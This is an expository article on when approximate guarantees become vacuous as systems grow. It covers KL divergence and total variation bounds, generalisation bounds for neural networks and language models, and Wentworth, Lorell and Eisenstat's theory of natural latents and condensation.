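# When approximate guarantees become vacuous as the modelled system grows

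## What approximate guarantees are and how their errors can depend on size

An approximate guarantee is a theorem or a measurement that establishes a property up to some error. Much of the theory behind AI alignment and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside trained networks) consists of such guarantees, because exact ones rarely hold for real systems. For example, a result might show that two concepts agree to within a few bits, or that a simple algorithm matches a network on most tests. How useful such a result is depends on the error, which often grows with the system. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) gives an extreme case. It applies a well-known kind of theorem, based on the size of a network's weights, to a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The theorem guarantees, with 99% probability, that the network misclassifies at most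 3.8 × 10²¹ per cent of new photographs. This bound also holds for a classifier that answers at random. The network actually misclassifies about 5.84% of its test photographs.

A bound is vacuous when the quantity it limits could not be worse than the bound allows. An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so an upper bound of 100% or more is vacuous. Definitions have a related defect when they allow trivial solutions, which are objects that meet the definition whatever the system's structure. For example, if a definition requires only a summary variable that can be recovered from each part of a system, a variable that never changes meets it but explains nothing.

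### Entropy, mutual information and two distances

The entropy of a random variable $X$ is the average information needed to specify its value:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x).$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2 and in nats when it is natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, or 0.693 nats, and 100 independent fair coins have 100 bits. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another, $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y)$. It is zero for independent variables and cannot exceed the entropy of either one. An upper bound of 10 bits on mutual information is therefore vacuous if one of the variables has only 8 bits of entropy, but quite strong if both have 1,000 bits.

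KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares two probability distributions. Read $P$ as the truth and $Q$ as somebody's model of it:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence from $P$ to $Q$ is the expected log ratio of their probabilities under $P$, or equivalently the average number of extra nats needed to encode data from $P$ with a code built for $Q$. It is zero only when the distributions are the same. It has no upper limit, and it is infinite if $Q$ gives zero probability to something that can happen under $P$. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the value. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent.

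Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event, $TV(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A)-Q(A)|$, so it never exceeds 1. Suppose a referee picks $P$ or $Q$ with equal chance and shows an observer one sample from it. The best possible observer misidentifies the distribution with probability $(1-TV)/2$, which falls from $1/2$, the error rate of guessing, at distance 0 to zero at distance 1.

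These two distances behave very differently as a system gets larger. KL divergence obeys a chain rule:

$$D(P_{XY}\,\|\,Q_{XY}) = D(P_X\,\|\,Q_X) + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[D(P_{Y\mid x}\,\|\,Q_{Y\mid x})\big].$$

The divergence over a pair of variables is the divergence on the first plus the average divergence on the second given the first, because the probability of a pair is a product and the logarithm turns products into sums. For $n$ independent, identical parts, the total is $n$ times the divergence on one part. Total variation cannot keep growing in proportion to $n$, because it is at most 1.

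Pinsker's inequality connects the two. With KL in nats,

$$TV(P,Q) \le \sqrt{D(P\,\|\,Q)/2}.$$

Mohan (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture 2*, course notes from the Indian Institute of Science. Any event has some probability $p$ under $P$ and $q$ under $Q$. Recording only whether the event happened discards information, which cannot increase KL divergence, so the divergence between a coin of bias $p$ and a coin of bias $q$ is at most $D(P\,\|\,Q)$. Calculus shows that the divergence between the coins is at least $2(p-q)^2$. Choosing the event for which $p$ and $q$ differ most gives the inequality.

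### Fair coins modelled with a bias of 0.55

Mohan's running example compares a fair coin with one of bias $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon = 0.05$, so the real coins are fair and independent, but the model gives heads a probability of 0.55 on every toss. The divergence for one coin is $-\tfrac12\ln(1-4\varepsilon^2)$, about 0.005 nats, and by the chain rule the divergence for $n$ coins is $n$ times that. The table compares the true distance with Pinsker's bound and with an alternative, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, $TV \le \sqrt{1-e^{-D}}$.

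| Coins | KL (nats) | Pinsker's bound | Bretagnolle–Huber bound | True total variation | Error on any one coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 400 | 2.01 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| 2,500 | 12.56 | 2.51 | 0.999998 | 0.99 | 0.05 |

For one coin, Pinsker's bound is almost exact. At 400 coins it exceeds 1 and becomes vacuous, although the true distance is only 0.68. This happens because the bound is loose, and a tighter inequality fixes it. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024), a paper on statistics with corrupted data, notes that Pinsker's inequality is vacuous once the divergence reaches 2 nats and lists Bretagnolle–Huber as one of two sharper replacements in that range. Bretagnolle–Huber gives 0.93 at 400 coins, but at 100 coins Pinsker's bound is still tighter.

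At 2,500 coins the error itself is large, so only a better model can help, not a tighter inequality. The event "at least 1,313 heads" has a true probability of about 0.6%, but the model assigns it about 99.4%. Anyone who sees the whole sequence can therefore tell the model from the truth with an error rate below 1%. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound is 0.999998, which is technically not vacuous because it is below 1, but it is too weak to be useful.

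But the distance of 0.99 applies to the entire sequence, so it doesn't matter to someone who only wants to bet on the next toss. For any single coin, the model is off by 0.05, whether there are ten coins or ten million. A per-coin error bound can also mislead someone who needs a total. Someone who uses the model to predict the number of heads in 2,500 tosses, knowing only that each coin's probability is within 0.05, will expect 1,375 heads when the true expected number is 1,250.

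A guarantee can give a disappointing number because the bound is loose, because the actual error is large, or because the error measures the wrong thing. A loose bound calls for better mathematics, a large error for a better model, and an error that measures the wrong thing for a different measure. You can't tell from the number alone which of these is needed.

### Ways of stating an error

The model's error on 2,500 coins is 12.56 nats in total, or 0.005 nats per coin. The total grows with the number of coins, but the error per coin doesn't. Quoting only the error per part hides this growth, which may be reasonable if the parts are what matter. A fixed limit on the total error becomes stricter for each part as the system grows. A limit of half a nat allows a bias of 0.55 on each of 100 coins, but only about 0.505 on each of 10,000. Engineers who use a KL budget to keep a trained policy close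 to a trusted one face the same choice between a limit per step and a limit for the whole run.

An average error also constrains the worst part of a system less as the system grows. An average of 0.005 nats over 100 coins could mean that the model is slightly off on every coin, or that it is perfect on 99 of them and assigns a 90% probability to heads on the last. With 1,000 coins, the same average allows the model to assign a 99.999% probability to heads on one coin if it is perfect on the rest. This is a serious weakness for a safety claim, where a single bad part may be the whole concern.

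How informative a relative error is depends on how demanding its baseline is. The 2,500 coins have a total entropy of 1,733 nats, so an error of 12.56 nats is about 0.7% of the entropy, and this ratio stays the same however many coins there are. Yet a person who knows nothing about the coins, and so gives heads and tails equal probability, has an error of exactly zero, which means the model does worse than ignorance despite its small relative error.

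Many theorems have the form "if the parts match to within $\varepsilon$, the whole matches to within $C\varepsilon$", and it matters whether $C$ depends on size. For the coins, the crudest argument adds up the distances, which gives $C = n$. This bound becomes vacuous at 20 coins, where the true distance is about 0.18. Mohan calls the resulting picture "deceptively optimistic" for anyone trying to detect the bias, because it suggests that a number of tosses of order $1/\varepsilon$ might be enough, when the number needed is of order $1/\varepsilon^2$. The true distance grows like $\sqrt n$ until it gets close to 1. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2017) contains a proof that this rate is right, up to a constant factor, for coins with a small bias.

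For general products of independent parts, there is no exact rule for calculating the total variation distance of the whole from the distances of the parts. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (2026) gives a simple formula that is correct up to universal constants, which do not depend on the number of parts. The estimate is therefore no worse for a large system than for a small one, though the distance itself can still be large. Universal constants do not help if nobody can compute them, and Bazinet and colleagues complain that some earlier bounds for neural networks depend on such constants.

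### Where the word "vacuous" comes from

Researchers in learning theory were complaining about vacuous bounds well before the problem reached alignment. Their question is how badly a trained model will do on new data, given how well it did on its training data. The classical answer, a generalisation bound, has roughly this shape:

$$\text{error on new data} \le \text{error on training data} + \sqrt{\frac{\text{complexity}}{\text{number of examples}}}.$$

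The VC dimension, a classical measure of complexity, is the largest number of examples that networks of a given design could label in every possible way. For neural networks it is typically at least the number of parameters, and modern networks have far more parameters than training examples. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) used 55,000 images of handwritten digits, and the best known upper limits on their networks' VC dimension ranged from 26 million to 187 million. They note that on this dataset even 72 units in the first layer are enough to make bounds based on VC dimension vacuous.

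A bound of this type depends only on the design of the network. Zhang and colleagues had recently shown that standard training can fit a network perfectly to random labels, from which there is nothing to learn. The same design does well on new pictures when trained on real labels. Because the bound is the same in both cases, it has to be large enough to cover the error of the network trained on random labels.

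Dziugaite and Roy used PAC-Bayes, in which the complexity term is a KL divergence. The researcher fixes a distribution over weights before seeing the data. After training, the researcher spreads the trained weights out into a second distribution, as broad as possible while the error stays low. The bound on the error increases with the divergence between the two distributions. On a two-class version of the digit task, the divergences were between 5,144 and 8,558 nats for networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million parameters, and the resulting upper bounds on the error were between 16% and 22%. The true error, estimated on held-out data, was near 3%, so the bounds were loose, but they still excluded most possible error rates. A sevenfold increase in parameters raised the bound only from 17% to 22%.

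As with the coins, the form of the inequality mattered. Using Pinsker's inequality for the last step would have given a ceiling of about 24% for the 600-unit network, whereas a sharper inversion gave 16%. Training on random labels raised the divergence to 201,131 nats and the bound to 1.352, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound should be uninformative in this case, since a guarantee that stayed informative on pure noise would have been false.

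The guarantee covers a network whose weights are redrawn at random for every prediction, which is slightly different from the network that training produced. Bazinet and colleagues avoid this by leaving the original network unchanged. They train a second network that is easier to certify, bound its error, and measure how often the two disagree on unlabelled pictures that neither has seen. The sum of the error bound and the disagreement rate is a bound for the original network. For the photograph classifier with the ceiling of 3.8 × 10²¹ per cent, their best result is 17.36%. A rival method gave 90.58%, which might count as non-vacuous because it is below 100%, but is still higher than the 90% error rate of random guessing among ten classes.

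### Bounds for language models

Judging whether a bound for a language model is vacuous requires a baseline, because the usual loss has no maximum. This loss is the average number of bits the model needs to encode the next token (a word or piece of a word), and it grows without limit as the probability given to the correct token approaches zero. A trivial baseline is a predictor that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. It needs $\log_2 V$ bits per token, where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, or 15.62 bits for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) calls a bound vacuous if it is no better than this baseline.

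The bound's complexity term is the model's compressed size in bits relative to the number of training documents. For the ordinary 124-million-parameter GPT-2, the bound was a vacuous 70.76 bits, though the model's loss on held-out text was 4.35 bits. A version compressed drastically during training had a bound of 12.12 bits, the first non-vacuous bound for a language model. However, this version had a held-out loss of 10.53 bits and often wrote ungrammatical text. The bound on its next-token error rate was 96.41%, compared with 99.99% for guessing. These bounds prove that the compressed model learned something general, but they give almost no information about a model anyone would want to use.

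Whether a bound falls below the threshold can also depend on how much data is used to compute it. In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026), the same theorem applied to the same model, the small GPT-2, gives a bound of 14.84 bits with 200,000 calibration samples and 20.11 bits with 32,000.

In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) derived bounds that count tokens instead of documents as data points. One of their datasets has 1.2 trillion tokens. With so many data points, the penalty for complexity shrinks and mild compression is enough, so they obtained non-vacuous bounds for models of up to 70 billion parameters that write good text. However, the new bound concerns the loss when the next token is redrawn in contexts from the training data, and it does not extend to new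 contexts. They defend using this loss by showing that, across GPT-2 models of several sizes, an estimate of it had a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks. That is decent evidence for using it as a proxy, but the correlation was observed in only a handful of models and the theorem does not cover it.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* that such bounds get better as models grow. They consider models trained with the most efficient split of computing power between model size and data, which is about one parameter for every 20 tokens. Because that ratio is fixed, the complexity per token stays constant as the model grows, if each parameter takes a fixed number of bits. In a typical case, they bound the gap between training loss and expected loss at about 1.8 nats per token. This is far from vacuous, since random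 guessing gives a loss of about 11 nats. But the bound is not tight, because the training loss is around 2 nats and the bound allows the expected loss to be nearly double that.

Scale helps less than the title might suggest. The variation of the loss from token to token and the accuracy lost by rounding the weights to a few bits both shrink as models grow, but these parts of the bound are small to begin with. The two parts that make up most of the bound do not shrink as long as the number of bits per parameter is fixed. Finzi and colleagues therefore estimate from the training curve how much information a model has absorbed, and find that it grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. If so, complexity per token falls with scale and the whole bound tightens. For the models they tested, this version gives looser bounds than simply counting parameters, though it should become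 the tighter of the two at around 20 or 30 billion parameters. The estimate also relies on an approximation where a proof would need a strict inequality, and on the current scaling trend continuing. The case for tighter bounds at scale is plausible, but a good part of it is extrapolation.

More recent work uses a higher baseline. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) studies a 4-billion-parameter model after further training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Because the starting model is fixed in advance, the bound counts only the change to the weights, which is compressed into very few numbers. The guaranteed accuracy is 9–51% above the starting model's accuracy and within 6–11% of the trained model's actual score. Beating the starting model is much harder than beating a random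 guess, and it shows that the extra training taught something that carries over to new problems. When the change was stored in a standard, less compact way, every bound was vacuous. The guarantee covers only problems from the same distribution as the training set, and as of July 2026 no one had shown that the same degree of compression would work on the much larger models in commercial use.

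## Natural latents: errors that add up over the observed variables

Two agents can make exactly the same predictions using different concepts. One physicist might describe a container of gas by its temperature, while another tracks the path of every molecule. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that its concept is a function of the other agent's concepts. They want an answer that covers humans and AI systems, people from different cultures, and old and new scientific theories.

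The agents, Alice and Bob, each have a model of the same observed variables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and the two models give these variables the same joint distribution. But each model has its own latent, an unobserved variable that must account for all the dependence between $X_1$ and $X_2$. Alice doesn't know which latent Bob uses, so she wants a guarantee that hers is a function of any latent he might use.

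### Mediation and redundancy

The answer rests on two conditions, both defined for any number of observables. A latent $\Lambda$ mediates between $X_1,\dots,X_n$ if the observables are independent given $\Lambda$. For example, the rolls of a die of unknown bias are dependent, because early rolls carry information about later ones, but they are independent given the bias. A latent $\Lambda'$ is redundant over the observables if each of them alone determines it, so that $\Lambda' = f_j(X_j)$ for every $j$. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets this condition, since measuring any one sizeable chunk of the gas reveals it. A natural latent is a latent that meets both conditions.

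The approximate versions allow an error in each:

$$D\Big(P[X,\Lambda]\,\Big\|\,P[\Lambda]\prod_j P[X_j\mid\Lambda]\Big)\le\varepsilon_{\text{med}},\qquad H(\Lambda'\mid X_j)\le\varepsilon_{\text{red}}\ \text{ for every } j.$$

With two observables, the mediation error is the mutual information between them given $\Lambda$, $I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)$. The redundancy error is the entropy of $\Lambda'$ given one observable. Both errors are in bits.

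Either condition alone has a trivial solution. A constant is redundant over any observables, and a copy of $X_1$ always mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$. If both conditions must hold exactly, a constant qualifies only when the observables are independent and so have no shared structure to find. But a constant has a mediation error of $I(X_1;X_2)$, so it is an approximate natural latent whenever the tolerance is at least that large. A useful tolerance therefore has to be well below the information that the observables share.

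Alice also needs a natural latent because Bob can use a copy of $X_1$ as his latent. Alice's latent is then a function of his only if $X_1$ determines it. Bob can also use a copy of $X_2$, so $X_2$ must determine Alice's latent too. Alice's latent, which already has to mediate, must therefore also be redundant.

Two observables have an exact natural latent only if they are independent given some quantity that each of them determines exactly. Wentworth and Lorell expect most interesting cases to be approximate, so the usefulness of their theory depends on how large the errors get.

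### Theorem 1 and its errors

Their first theorem shows that a natural latent is also enough for Alice. If $\Lambda$ mediates and $\Lambda'$ is redundant over the same observables, then $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$, with

$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)\le\varepsilon_{\text{med}}+2\varepsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

The theorem applies with Bob's latent as the mediator $\Lambda$ and Alice's as the redundant latent $\Lambda'$. Wentworth and Lorell prove it with diagrams. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a shorter proof with entropies, which takes three steps for two observables.

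The first step splits the entropy that remains in $\Lambda'$ according to whether $X_1$ would remove it:

$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)=H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda,X_1)+I(\Lambda';X_1\mid\Lambda).$$

Extra knowledge never raises entropy on average, so the first term is at most $H(\Lambda'\mid X_1)$, which is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$.

The second step adds $X_2$ to the mutual information, which can only increase it, and applies the chain rule:

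$$I(\Lambda';X_1\mid\Lambda)\le I(X_2;X_1\mid\Lambda)+I(\Lambda';X_1\mid\Lambda,X_2).$$

The first term on the right is the mediation error.

The last step bounds the remaining term by the entropy of $\Lambda'$ given $\Lambda$ and $X_2$, which is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ because $X_2$ alone nearly determines $\Lambda'$. The total bound therefore includes the redundancy error twice, once for each observable, and the mediation error once. Intuitively, $\Lambda$ is the only channel between $X_1$ and $X_2$, so any information found in both must also be in $\Lambda$.

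If Alice's and Bob's latents are both natural, the theorem applies in both directions, and each latent nearly determines the other. The theorem shows that a translation exists, but not how to find one. It also requires Alice and Bob to agree on how to divide the world into $X_1$ and $X_2$.

### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin whose bias is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The two batches are $X_1$ and $X_2$, the bias is $\Lambda$, and $\Lambda'$ is the median of the first batch, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often.

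The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch determines its own median exactly. The second batch usually reveals it too, but leaves 0.058 bits of entropy on average. Most of this comes from the roughly 6% of possible biases that are within about 0.03 of one half, where the first batch's median still has about 1 bit of entropy. With $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}=0.058$, the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

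This bound is informative because the median has an entropy of about 1 bit. Knowing the bias must therefore remove at least 88% of the uncertainty about the median.

The 0.12-bit bound is looser than it needs to be because the theorem counts the redundancy error for both batches, although the first batch has none. Counting only each batch's own error gives 0.058 bits, an improvement that Wentworth and Lorell leave to the reader as an exercise. The true entropy of the median given the bias is about 0.041 bits.

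Larger batches tighten the bound because the redundancy error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of flips per batch. With one flip per batch, the error is 0.918 bits and the theorem's bound is 1.84 bits, which is vacuous for a 1-bit latent. A constant is not a trivial solution here, because two batches of 1,000 flips share about 3.9 bits of information and a constant would leave all of it unexplained.

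### One thousand rolls of a die

The number of observables is a different measure of size, and increasing it can weaken the guarantee. For example, 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias can be treated as 1,000 separate observables. A single roll gives very little information about the bias, so the bias is far from redundant in the sense defined above. Wentworth and Lorell still call it an approximate natural latent, because any 999 of the rolls give almost the same estimate as all 1,000.

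That reasoning fits the weaker redundancy condition in the March 2025 version of Wentworth and Lorell's paper, which requires only that dropping any one observable loses no information about the latent. That version also allows latents with some randomness of their own, which a separate result converts into deterministic ones. The weaker condition admits many more latents, but its theorem is weaker. The proof in *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* goes through the observables one at a time and adds up their errors. If each of the $n$ observables has a mediation error of $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ and a redundancy error of $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$, the total is $n(\varepsilon_{\text{med}}+\varepsilon_{\text{red}})$. Wentworth and Lorell call the bound for the die "quite poor" and recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as another.

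They give no figures for the die, but a coin shows how much grouping can matter. A coin of unknown bias is flipped 1,000 times, and the latent records whether at least 500 flips were heads. Losing one flip matters only if the other 999 contain exactly 499 heads, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The redundancy error is therefore only 0.001 bits per flip, but over 1,000 flips the errors add up to 1 bit. The latent has only 1 bit of entropy, so the bound is vacuous. More flips do not help, because the error per flip shrinks in proportion and the total stays at 1 bit.

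With two blocks of 500 flips, losing one block leaves about 0.041 bits of uncertainty about the latent. The sum has only two terms, so the bound is about 0.08 bits. Only the division of the flips into observables has changed, not the coin or the latent.

Grouping helps less when the latent is very detailed, such as the coin's exact bias. Given the other 999 flips, one more flip provides about 0.0007 bits of information about the bias, so the 1,000 errors add up to about 0.72 bits. Given one block of 500 flips, the other block provides half a bit, so the two errors add up to 1 bit. The grouped bound is slightly worse because each half of the data leaves out some of the finer detail about the bias. The exact bias cannot meet the stricter condition, which measures redundancy by entropy, because no finite number of flips determines a continuous quantity exactly. The bias has to be rounded first.

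Grouping also gives up information about smaller parts of the system. Someone who has seen only ten rolls may not be able to infer a latent that each block of 500 rolls reveals. Rolls within a block can also depend on each other in ways that neither agent's latent explains, because the mediation condition now covers only dependence between blocks.

The choice of blocks can also determine which latent exists. Suppose someone swaps the die for an unrelated one after roll 500. The first and second halves are then independent and share only a constant. If the blocks are instead the odd-numbered and even-numbered rolls, each contains 250 rolls of each die, and both biases can be recovered from either block. A good bound for one grouping therefore doesn't show that the grouping captures the structure of interest.

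*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* states the stricter version of the theorem for any two separate groups of observables, and the number of observables does not appear in the bound. The difficulty is then finding two groups that each reveal the latent but share little other information.

### Condensation: a latent for each subset

A natural latent captures only what all the observables, or all the blocks, have in common. Many concepts are narrower: the topic of a document affects every word in it, but the subject of one sentence may affect only a few. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) allows for this by giving each latent an index, which is the subset of observables it contributes to. A model can have a latent $Y_A$ for every subset $A$, though most will usually be empty. The latents that contribute to an observable must together determine it exactly.

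Eisenstat scores such a model by how economically it answers questions. To answer a question about a set $B$ of observables, someone reads every latent that contributes to at least one of them. The conditioned score is the total entropy of what they read, where each latent counts only for what it adds to the latents with larger indices:

$$S(B)=\sum_{A\cap B\neq\emptyset}H\big(Y_A\mid Y_{A'}\text{ for all }A'\supsetneq A\big).$$

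The score can't be lower than $H(X_B)$, the entropy of the answer. A perfect condensation reaches this minimum for every $B$.

*Elementary condensation* illustrates the score with three words. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and each word is then one of two from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". The topic and the three word choices have 1 bit each, for a total of 4 bits. The table compares three ways of storing them.

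| Question | Minimum (bits) | Each word stored whole | Topic indexed to all three words | Topic indexed to words 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Storing each word whole is the trivial solution because it works for any data and finds no shared concept. The score penalises it because the reader has to read the topic again with every word. With $n$ words, the excess on a question about all of them is $n-1$ bits. A fixed tolerance on the total therefore excludes the trivial solution by a wider margin as the text grows, but a tolerance of 1 bit per word would allow it at any length. The last column shows that finding the right concept is not enough if its index is wrong.

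A natural latent gives the simplest kind of condensation. The natural latent is indexed to all the observables, and the rest of each observable's information goes in a latent indexed to that observable alone. The score then exceeds the minimum by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}+\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ on every question.

### How the errors add up in condensation

Eisenstat's main result is that good condensations of the same observables approximately agree. Each latent in a condensation can be grouped with all the latents whose indices contain its own. If two condensations are perfect, their corresponding groups are functions of each other.

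For imperfect condensations, Eisenstat's Theorem 6.8 bounds the entropy that remains in some of one model's latents once a chosen set of the other model's latents is known. The argument is a repeated version of Theorem 1. Let $W$ be one of Alice's latents, and let $U$ and $V$ be two sets of Bob's latents that each nearly determine it. The latents that belong to both sets then also nearly determine it:

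$$H(W\mid Y_{U\cap V})\le H(W\mid Y_U)+H(W\mid Y_V)+I(Y_U;Y_V\mid Y_{U\cap V}).$$

In this inequality, the shared latents act as the mediator, and $W$ is redundant over the two sets.

The proof narrows Bob's latents down to the ones that match $W$ by removing the unwanted ones one at a time. Each step uses the observables that one unwanted latent does not contribute to. If these observables are enough to recover $W$, then so are Bob's latents that produce them, which do not include the unwanted one. Each removal adds a term for how well those observables reveal $W$, and each combination of two sets adds a mutual information term. Removing $k$ latents this way gives up to $2k-1$ terms.

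The number of terms could be very large. Three observables have seven non-empty subsets, and 20 have more than a million. Even 100 removals with errors of 0.01 bits per term give a bound of nearly 2 bits, which is vacuous for a latent that records a yes-or-no fact.

Eisenstat's definition of an "almost perfect condensation" keeps this sum small with three conditions. The first limits the number of latents, and hence the number of terms. The second requires that each latent can be recovered, to within a small error, from any sufficiently large part of the observables it contributes to. The third applies to sets of latents that include, along with any latent, all those with larger indices. Any two such sets must be nearly independent given the latents they share. With at most $m$ latents and an error of $\varepsilon$ in each condition, the error in recovering a single latent is less than $2m\varepsilon$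 bits.

If the conditioned score is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum on the relevant questions, the second and third conditions hold with error $\varepsilon$. The converse needs a stronger version of the second condition, and the errors again add up over the latents. A model with many latents can therefore satisfy every condition closely and still have a poor total score.

For a one-to-one match between Alice's latents and Bob's, Eisenstat also requires that the latents be well separated. Of any two latents that each contribute to several observables, at least one must contribute to many that the other does not. Without this requirement, each latent still corresponds to a small set of the other agent's latents. Eisenstat's main example uses a collection of biased dice. Each observation is the sum of a few rolls, and each die contributes to many observations. The example satisfies the conditions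 for suitable numbers of dice and observations, but Eisenstat considers it rather artificial and wants more natural ones.

Evidence from trained networks is limited so far. *Elementary condensation* applies the score to features from small language models, including GPT-2 small. On artificial data with seven known shared concepts, features from a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to rebuild activations from a few active features) achieved 86% of the possible improvement over the trivial solution. This result suggests that the score can detect real structure, but it does not test the uniqueness theorem, which would require comparing the concepts in two models that both score well.

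### Systems with structure at every scale

Eisenstat argues that almost perfect condensation is too strict for systems without clear gaps between large and small structures. For example, a picture of a tree might have one latent for the tree's overall shape and another for a branch. To show that the tree latent does not depend on the branch latent, the proof requires recovering the tree's shape from pixels outside the branch. This works if the branch is small, but if it is a large part of the tree, the shape can't be recovered very well from the other pixels, and the error terms grow.

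A random walk, which moves up or down at random at each step, has this problem at every scale. One way to model it is to record the position at some point near the middle, then at a point within each half, and so on. The walk's past and future are independent given its present position, so every choice of points satisfies the independence condition exactly. But if Alice and Bob choose different points, their latents don't match one-to-one. Eisenstat expects at most that a few of Bob's latents, from similar or higher levels, determine each of Alice's fairly well.

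The Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that tend to align with their neighbours, is harder still. Near its critical temperature, it forms large regions of aligned magnets that contain smaller, similarly shaped islands, which contain smaller islands in turn. Physicists have several schemes for choosing coarse-grained variables to summarise such a system. Eisenstat would like a theorem relating the variables from two such schemes, but almost perfect condensation does not give one.

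As one remedy, Eisenstat proposes changing what counts as enough observations. The current definition counts observables, so a hundred neighbouring pixels count the same as a hundred scattered ones, even though the scattered ones give more information about the shape of a large region. A condition based on how well the observations cover the region would fit such cases better. The uniqueness theorem allows this because it only needs small errors for the particular sets of observables that its proof uses. However, someone has to choose the new condition for each kind of system, and Eisenstat would prefer that choice to be approximately unique.

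## Deterministic natural latents: finding a constant that does not depend on size

Wentworth and Lorell's Theorem 1 requires each observable to determine the latent almost completely, so it applies to a coin's exact bias only after the bias is rounded. Rounding is easy for a coin, but proving that something similar always works, with an error bound whose constant doesn't depend on the size of the system, was much harder. The proof followed a cash prize, a published proof that failed, and another year of work, in which language models eventually did most of the proving.

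### Stochastic and deterministic natural latents

Natural latents over two observables $X$ and $Y$ come in two kinds. They share the mediation condition but have different redundancy conditions.

| Kind of latent | Mediation error | Redundancy errors |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | $I(X;Y\mid\Lambda)$ | $I(\Lambda;X\mid Y)$ and $I(\Lambda;Y\mid X)$ |
| Deterministic | $I(X;Y\mid\Lambda)$ | $H(\Lambda\mid X)$ and $H(\Lambda\mid Y)$ |

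For a stochastic natural latent, someone who knows one observable learns almost nothing more about the latent from the other. Theorem 1 requires the deterministic kind.

A reader's comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, which Wentworth and Lorell posted in August 2025, gives an everyday example. The temperature affects both whether a mirror fogs up and whether a person has goosebumps. Given the temperature, fogging and goosebumps are nearly independent, and after seeing one, a person learns little more about the temperature from the other. But neither reveals the exact temperature, so the temperature is only a stochastic natural latent. A cruder variable, whether the temperature is one at which the mirror fogs, is nearly deterministic, provided that goosebumps appear at almost the same temperatures.

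Every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one, with errors that are no larger, because $H(\Lambda\mid X)$ is never less than $I(\Lambda;Y\mid X)$. But a good stochastic latent can have large deterministic errors. Attaching 1,000 random bits to $\Lambda$ leaves its stochastic errors unchanged but adds 1,000 bits to each of its deterministic redundancy errors. At most, we can hope that whenever a good stochastic latent exists, a good deterministic latent also exists, though it may be a different one.

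A theorem connecting stochastic and deterministic natural latents would be useful in practice, because researchers could search for the first kind and reason about the second. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) points out that two agents who each find a deterministic natural latent can expect to mean the same thing by it, because Theorem 1 applies in both directions. Stochastic latents carry no such guarantee, because each may contain its own noise, but they are easier to look for in data. Wentworth and Lorell suggest searching for sets of three variables in which each mediates between the other two.

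The connection is easy to prove when the errors are exactly zero. In that case, a stochastic natural latent exists only if the possible pairs of values of $X$ and $Y$ fall into separate blocks, where each value of $X$ or $Y$ occurs in only one block and $X$ and $Y$ are independent within each block. The block's label is then a deterministic natural latent, because either $X$ or $Y$ alone determines it.

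Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that the connection also holds approximately. In its present form, the conjecture concerns the sum of the three errors. It asserts that there is one number $C$ such that, for every pair of observables and every latent $\Lambda$, some function $\Gamma$ of the observables satisfies

$$I(X;Y\mid\Gamma)+H(\Gamma\mid X)+H(\Gamma\mid Y)\;\le\;C\,\big[I(X;Y\mid\Lambda)+I(\Lambda;X\mid Y)+I(\Lambda;Y\mid X)\big].$$

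The number $C$ has to work for observables with two possible values and for observables with billions.

### Three latents that every distribution has

In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof. They hoped for a factor of about 2 or 3 and had little interest in bounds that stay above zero as the original error shrinks to zero. In the discussion that followed, Wentworth explained that if the permitted error is large enough, possibly growing with the system's size or entropy, a deterministic natural latent always exists and the claim becomes trivial.

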